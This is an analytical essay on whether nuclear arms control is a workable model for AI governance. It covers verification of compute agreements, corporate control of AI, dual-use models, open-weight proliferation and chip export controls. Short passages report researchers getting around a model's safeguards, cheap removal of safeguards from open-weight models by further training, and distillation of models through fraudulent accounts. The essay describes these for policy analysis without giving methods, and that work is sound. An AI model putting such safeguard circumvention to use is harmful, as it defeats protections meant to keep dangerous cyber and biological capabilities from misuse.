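*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a country declares is what it claims to be, and that there is no undeclared computing in either known or hidden data centers. Based on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts, the paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that one layer might still catch a cheat who got past another. The plan covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

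| Layer | What it would detect | What is ready and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Basic versions are common; they need better protection against a hostile state |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Some could fit existing chips; the devices and the analysis need development |
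| Sensors such as power meters | Computing missing from the declared total | Some could fit existing chips; inspectors also need computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | False declarations and hidden sites | Could start soon; results depend on the staff's loyalties |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Could start soon; people may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Already exists; other countries cannot easily check the findings |

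Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until engineers have built working versions and tested them by trying to defeat them. For now, the human layers are the most usable, though also the least certain.

Ordinary inspection could also begin soon. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from an institute that wants a halt to advanced AI development, describes a START-like arrangement in which inspectors visit data centers to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. According to the summary, these inspections could start almost immediately with current technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification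 Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspection as fairly well established too, and suggests testing such methods on exported chips before a wider agreement depends on them.

Counting chips does not show how they are used. The same chips can train a new model or answer questions with an existing one, and an agreement might ban the first and allow the second. Training tends to leave a distinctive pattern of electricity use and network traffic, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that operators might disguise forbidden work as permitted work. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results if they had a computer that both sides trusted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of this problem by exploring ways to record all data entering and leaving a cluster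 without relying on a processor that both sides must trust.

Company records would help only if outsiders checked them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log all its computing and publish how much goes to making models more capable. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that stronger audits could cut the error to about 6 percent even when companies had good reason to cheat. For a company with a million H100s, that error would still amount to 60,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in 48 days.

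Better monitoring also has a political drawback, because the access that reassures one side may expose the other's secrets. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. He thinks AI makes the problem worse, because better tools for analyzing a rival's records make it easier both to detect cheating and to steal secrets. New START's inspectors could count covered warheads without learning how they worked. Inspectors of AI development would need a similar way to check compliance without learning secrets, and the cryptographic methods that might provide one are still immature.

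Even perfect checking would show only that a country had kept the rule. Baker and colleagues stress that a model trained below the agreed limit may still be dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz, who cite Kissinger and Allison's essay and support AI arms control, argue that any trained expert could confirm a neutron detector's reading against an objective standard, but that researchers have no accepted way to measure in advance what harm an AI system will do.

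### The argument that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject arms control as a model for AI, though they do not discuss Allison. They argue mainly that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain from any agreement that slowed everyone down. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and a Soviet record of compliance that they call "extremely poor".

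They also think effective verification is close to impossible. The same model can draft a legal brief and a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. They add that computing time, trained models and engineering talent are hard to inspect or cap.

The claim is too strong for computing time, which the formula above measures. It also fits badly with Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal that the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them. A government has to keep track of chips to deny them to anyone, and Dodge and Hochberg admit that current enforcement has gaps.

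Their argument about cheating is more serious, but Cold War treaties did not depend on Soviet honesty. Paul Nitze, who helped negotiate several of them, held that verification was good enough if it caught a militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond. By that standard, verification often worked. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear down the radar, which had never gone into operation.

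The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a better example for Dodge and Hochberg than the ones they use. It banned germ weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program until tens of thousands of people worked on it, in laboratories that could pass for civilian ones. Distrustful governments can keep agreements that they are able to check, but the Soviet Union broke this one, which other governments could not check. A data center with 100,000 chips is more like the radar, while a small team with an efficient algorithm is more like the germ laboratories and would be harder to detect.

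Chinese specialists have shown some interest in verification, which is unexpected given Dodge and Hochberg's account. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security center, Dong calls for tamper-evident records and for cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's inner workings. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, explores what the two countries could check together. But scholars do not decide whether inspectors may enter a Chinese data center, and the incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 includes no verification.

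Nitze's standard is also much harder to meet with AI. One extra missile would have made little difference to arsenals of thousands, so inspectors could miss a few without serious consequences, but a single hidden training run might produce the model that an agreement was meant to prevent. Inspectors would also have less time. Washington lost little by waiting six years for Moscow to admit to the Krasnoyarsk radar, while a 48-day training run could finish before the two governments had arranged an inspection.

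## Private companies, dual use and the spread of AI models

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else, which was easier because the material for a bomb is very hard to make. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Most power plants need uranium that is 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and bombs generally use about 90 percent. Raising the share takes thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at great speed. Plutonium, the alternative, is made in a reactor and then separated from the radioactive spent fuel in a chemical plant. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

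A would-be nuclear power needs more than knowledge. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that it also needs precision manufacturing, missiles or aircraft, tests and a system of command. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya bought parts and even a bomb design, but it never got an enrichment plant running and gave up the project in 2003.

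The Nonproliferation Treaty relies on this scarcity. It recognizes five nuclear states, which had all tested a bomb before 1967, and bars them from passing weapons on. The other members, 185 by Allison's count, get access to civilian nuclear technology and must accept IAEA inspections. Inspectors compare each country's records of its nuclear material with what they measure on site, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits.

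The treaty has had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003. India tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and exporting countries responded by coordinating their controls on nuclear sales. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document, and according to Shaw and colleagues, negotiators had already removed every reference to AI from the draft.

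### Companies own the technology

Nonproliferation was a bargain among governments, which could keep it because they controlled the technology. Allison wrote in 2024 that nuclear weapons were "invented by governments, owned by governments, and monopolized by governments". Private firms did much of the work (DuPont built and ran the American plutonium reactors during the war), but under contract, and a 1946 law made the nuclear material government property. With AI, companies own the chips and decide which models to train, which risks to accept and what to tell the public. They also employ the people who know most about the technology.

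Some people alarmed by AI want the US government to nationalize the leading companies. Allison calls this "sheer fantasy" in today's United States. Americans trust their government far less than they did after the Second World War, and politicians depend on money from the wealthy people and companies they would have to confront. This is also why he expected the government to do no better at limiting AI than it had with social media, unless a catastrophe changed the politics.

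Events in 2026 went against part of that forecast. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the license requirement unprecedented.

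The government took two of the world's most capable models off the market with a letter, even though no catastrophe had happened. According to the company statement that MLex (2026) published on July 1, after the department had lifted the controls, the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Allison's comparison with social media looks too pessimistic on this point, although the order restricted only who could use the models and did not limit what Anthropic could train.

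The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is harder to reconcile with Allison's account. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) traces the dispute to the company's request for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional because it retaliated against the company for its speech.

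In this case, a private company asked for the kind of limit on use that Allison counts as arms control, and the government rejected it. During the Cold War, no contractor that built warheads could bargain over their use.

The government has been weaker when it wanted research to stop. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced tighter access to the findings and new safeguards, but no pause. Under the 1946 law, information about bomb design was secret as soon as anyone produced it.

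The companies themselves have done more to slow training. OpenAI announced in September that it would pause training of its most advanced models because of safety concerns (Pazzanese, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026). On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his company had delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days. A pause by one company does little while its rivals continue, the same problem Kissinger and Allison saw in a pause by one country.

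Allison's forecast has therefore held up better for the training of models than for their release. If Washington and Beijing agreed to restrict who may use certain models, a president could enforce much of the American side of the agreement with powers like those the Commerce Department used in June. A limit on training would require a new law or the companies' consent.

Shaw and colleagues, who do not discuss Allison's essays, conclude that AI companies now belong in arms control. A company's decision about how to release a model can affect the danger from nuclear and biological weapons before any government has written a rule. They propose "anticipatory arms control", meaning restraint agreed before a technology is militarized or too widespread to restrict. In April 2026 their institute brought more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and weapons laboratories to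 Pacific Grove, California. The organizers later issued seven principles, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons and a duty for AI developers to help assess risks in advance.

The model for this meeting was the 1975 Asilomar conference, held in the same town, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA. In 1976 the US government made similar precautions a condition of its grants. The biologists depended heavily on public money, whereas AI companies depend on investors and customers. Shaw and colleagues concede that many firms and investors do not yet regard nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. Some companies are more willing to support restraint. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, described Anthropic as urging its rivals toward an AI arms control regime.

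### One model under two sets of safeguards

Nuclear technology is also dual use, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power plant or a bomb. But inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is, and most businesses don't need enrichment centrifuges.

There is no such measurement for AI. A model that can find a software flaw for someone who wants to fix it can also find it for someone who wants to exploit it. Anthropic dealt with this in November 2026 by releasing one model as two products, which it described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Cybersecurity and biomedical research organizations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

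A set of safeguards and a list of approved customers therefore separate the civilian product from the restricted one. Nuclear suppliers also vet their customers, but a power plant's fuel cannot explode like a bomb even if someone steals it. Anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards immediately gains a restricted capability, which is why the Amazon researchers' report mattered so much in June.

Shaw and colleagues draw on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that restraint is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and when it is used throughout both the armed forces and the economy. AI has both properties. A ban on models that can find software flaws would also take a tool away from the people who repair software, whereas a government could ban a class of missile without disrupting any other industry.

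Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks nuclear weapons are the wrong precedent for AI. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025), published by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, classes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broad human-level abilities, as an information technology. In her view, it does no physical damage until someone connects it to a weapon, a pipeline or a water plant. She discusses the nuclear comparison in general and does not mention Allison.

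Dumbacher compares how governments have responded to different technologies. They have treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, aviation and spaceflight. They have UN expert reports and confidence-building measures for cyberattacks, but nothing for automation, which has been used to guide missiles for decades. She expects governments to treat advanced AI more like cyberattacks and automation, because its harms are hard to see and leaders do not want to give up an advantage to prevent them.

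Her prediction fits what Washington and Beijing have done so far, since their 2026 agreement on an incident channel is a confidence-building measure. But one of her own examples, radio, counts against it. Radio is also an information technology, and the International Telecommunication Union's rules on who may use which frequencies are a binding treaty. Governments mostly obey them because a country that jams its neighbors' signals can expect interference with its own. This is close to Allison's idea of shared interest and suggests that AI agreements have the best chance where a violation would also hurt the violator.

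### Why nobody can recall a model

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can refuse customers, watch for misuse and switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and run it without contacting the company, and taking the file off the website doesn't affect copies already downloaded. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that users can bypass the built-in safeguards, for example by training the model a little further. The chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives put the cost of removing these safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

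Committee chairs Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. On November 20, 2026, they reported through the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that American companies from startups to the Fortune 500 were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

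The chairs compared the trend with the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove. They expect models to be harder to remove, because a developer can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. Models also spread indirectly. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models and reproduce their abilities, even though the developer whose model they copied had kept its weights secret.

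The chairs' most worrying example is a September 2026 report by an American AI company that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The model's ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A nonproliferation policy that relied on American companies to withhold such a model would have delayed the spread of this capability by about five months.

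The chairs do not propose to stop the spread of open-weight models. Their 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open-weight models to compete with them. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argued that ending American open-weight development would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models. Both positions are sensible as industrial policy, but as nonproliferation policy they resemble responding to Soviet exports of nuclear bombs by exporting better American ones. The comparison is imperfect because most uses of these models are harmless.

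The danger posed by this spread is still unclear. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues at the Belfer Center (2026) studied how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might lead to an attack, and made nine falsifiable predictions. Stephen Casper told Pazzanese that they count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

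That threshold is far below the damage from a nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack could cross it without killing anyone. NotPetya, a 2017 Russian cyberattack, caused about $10 billion in damage without modern AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Washington think tank CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. Antonia Juelich, one of Casper's co-authors, reports in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) that the Nigerian group Boko Haram already uses AI in combat and daily operations. This routine use fits the CSIS forecast but does not rule out a much worse attack later.

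A large attack might also bring about the exception in Allison's forecast. According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), such an attack would make heavy regulation more likely, including limits on distributing models. After India's nuclear test in 1974, exporters could tighten their control of nuclear material because most of it was still in guarded buildings. After an attack with an open-weight model, however, governments could restrict new models but could not recall those already in circulation, including the one used in the attack.

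### Chips and the two-country lead

Defenders of the nuclear comparison can reply that AI has its own scarce material, the advanced chip. Almost all such chips come from a few companies, and no one can train a frontier model without large numbers of them. Because of this, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022.

Allison moderated a forum at Harvard on October 5, 2026, with Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), Sullivan put the American lead over China in frontier AI at about six months and credited most of it to chips. He said China made only about 4 percent as many chips as the American company Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access to chips abroad brought its effective share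 closer to 40 percent.

If both percentages use the same base, about nine tenths of China's effective supply comes from chips it did not make. Chips are scarce there, since China's own factories cannot yet meet its needs, but they are poorly controlled. A nuclear nonproliferation regime would be weak if its inspectors lost track of plutonium on that scale.

Chips also differ from fissile material in a way that better enforcement would not fix. Each bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, so a country with 100 bombs has had to make enough material for 100. A developer needs thousands of chips to train a model once, but after that anyone can copy the weights for almost nothing and run them on far fewer chips. Chip controls can restrict who creates frontier models and how many copies someone can run at once, but they cannot keep a published model from a small group that needs only a few copies.

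Allison's premise that the United States and China form a duopoly still holds for training the most advanced models. Sullivan's figure leaves China close behind, and the other speaker, Ylli Bajraktari, who once led a US commission on AI and national security, called the race increasingly "neck and neck". But the premise fails for access to powerful AI, because companies, universities and criminals around the world can run models only months behind the best. In the nuclear case, nearly all the countries that had bombs had made them themselves.

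Allison's ranking has each power preferring a small club to a large one, so he also assumes that both want to keep others out, but China has done nearly the opposite. Its cabinet has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee, and its developers sell at prices that American companies struggle to match. Giving models away wins users for a country that is behind and weakens the leader's business.

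That policy may be changing. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Washington and Beijing had both signaled plans to rein in open-weight models, and that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would cover them. Washington mainly wanted to protect American investment, and China's reasons may be just as commercial. These motives need not matter, since the superpowers did not limit the spread of the bomb out of generosity either. The Soviet Union gave China extensive help with its nuclear program in the 1950s, cut it off, and signed the Nonproliferation Treaty nine years later. A government can come to support nonproliferation after spreading the technology itself, though any AI models it has already let out will remain available.

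### Asking for China's help while denying it chips

In November 2023, a month after Kissinger and Allison's essay appeared, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, The Strategist, published an article responding to them by name. *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) said it "seems an unlikely proposition" that Washington could persuade Beijing to help build a nonproliferation system while running export controls aimed at China.

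The objection depends on two meanings of containment. The chip controls are meant to contain a rival, as the United States tried to contain the Soviet Union, while nonproliferation is meant to contain a danger, which in the case of AI requires China's cooperation. The Strategist predicted that Washington would have to choose between them, and noted that China had already responded to the chip controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need.

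Cold War history gives Allison a partial answer, since it suggests that rivals can withhold technology from each other and still cooperate against its spread. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran a committee, known as CoCom, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. During those years Washington and Moscow negotiated the test ban, the Nonproliferation Treaty and SALT.

But by the time those talks began, the Soviet Union had its own bombs and made its own uranium and plutonium. CoCom could make Soviet industry less efficient but could not end the country's status as a nuclear power. The chip controls restrict the main input to AI, the technology the two countries would be trying to contain, and they work best if China falls further behind. China would be helping to keep others out of a small group of AI powers while the United States tried to weaken China's position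 in it. The Australian objection is therefore stronger than the CoCom precedent suggests.

The Nonproliferation Treaty offered civilian technology in return for inspections. The United States could similarly offer China more chips if China let inspectors into the data centers that used them and stopped its companies from publishing the most dangerous models. Kissinger and Allison did not propose this trade. The United States would lose part of the lead that Sullivan credits to chips, and China would have to open its data centers and give up a strategy that has won it users around the world. Sullivan told Allison's forum that he did not think China was ready for an agreement on slowing frontier AI, though he expected the two countries to need some kind of diplomacy before the period was over.
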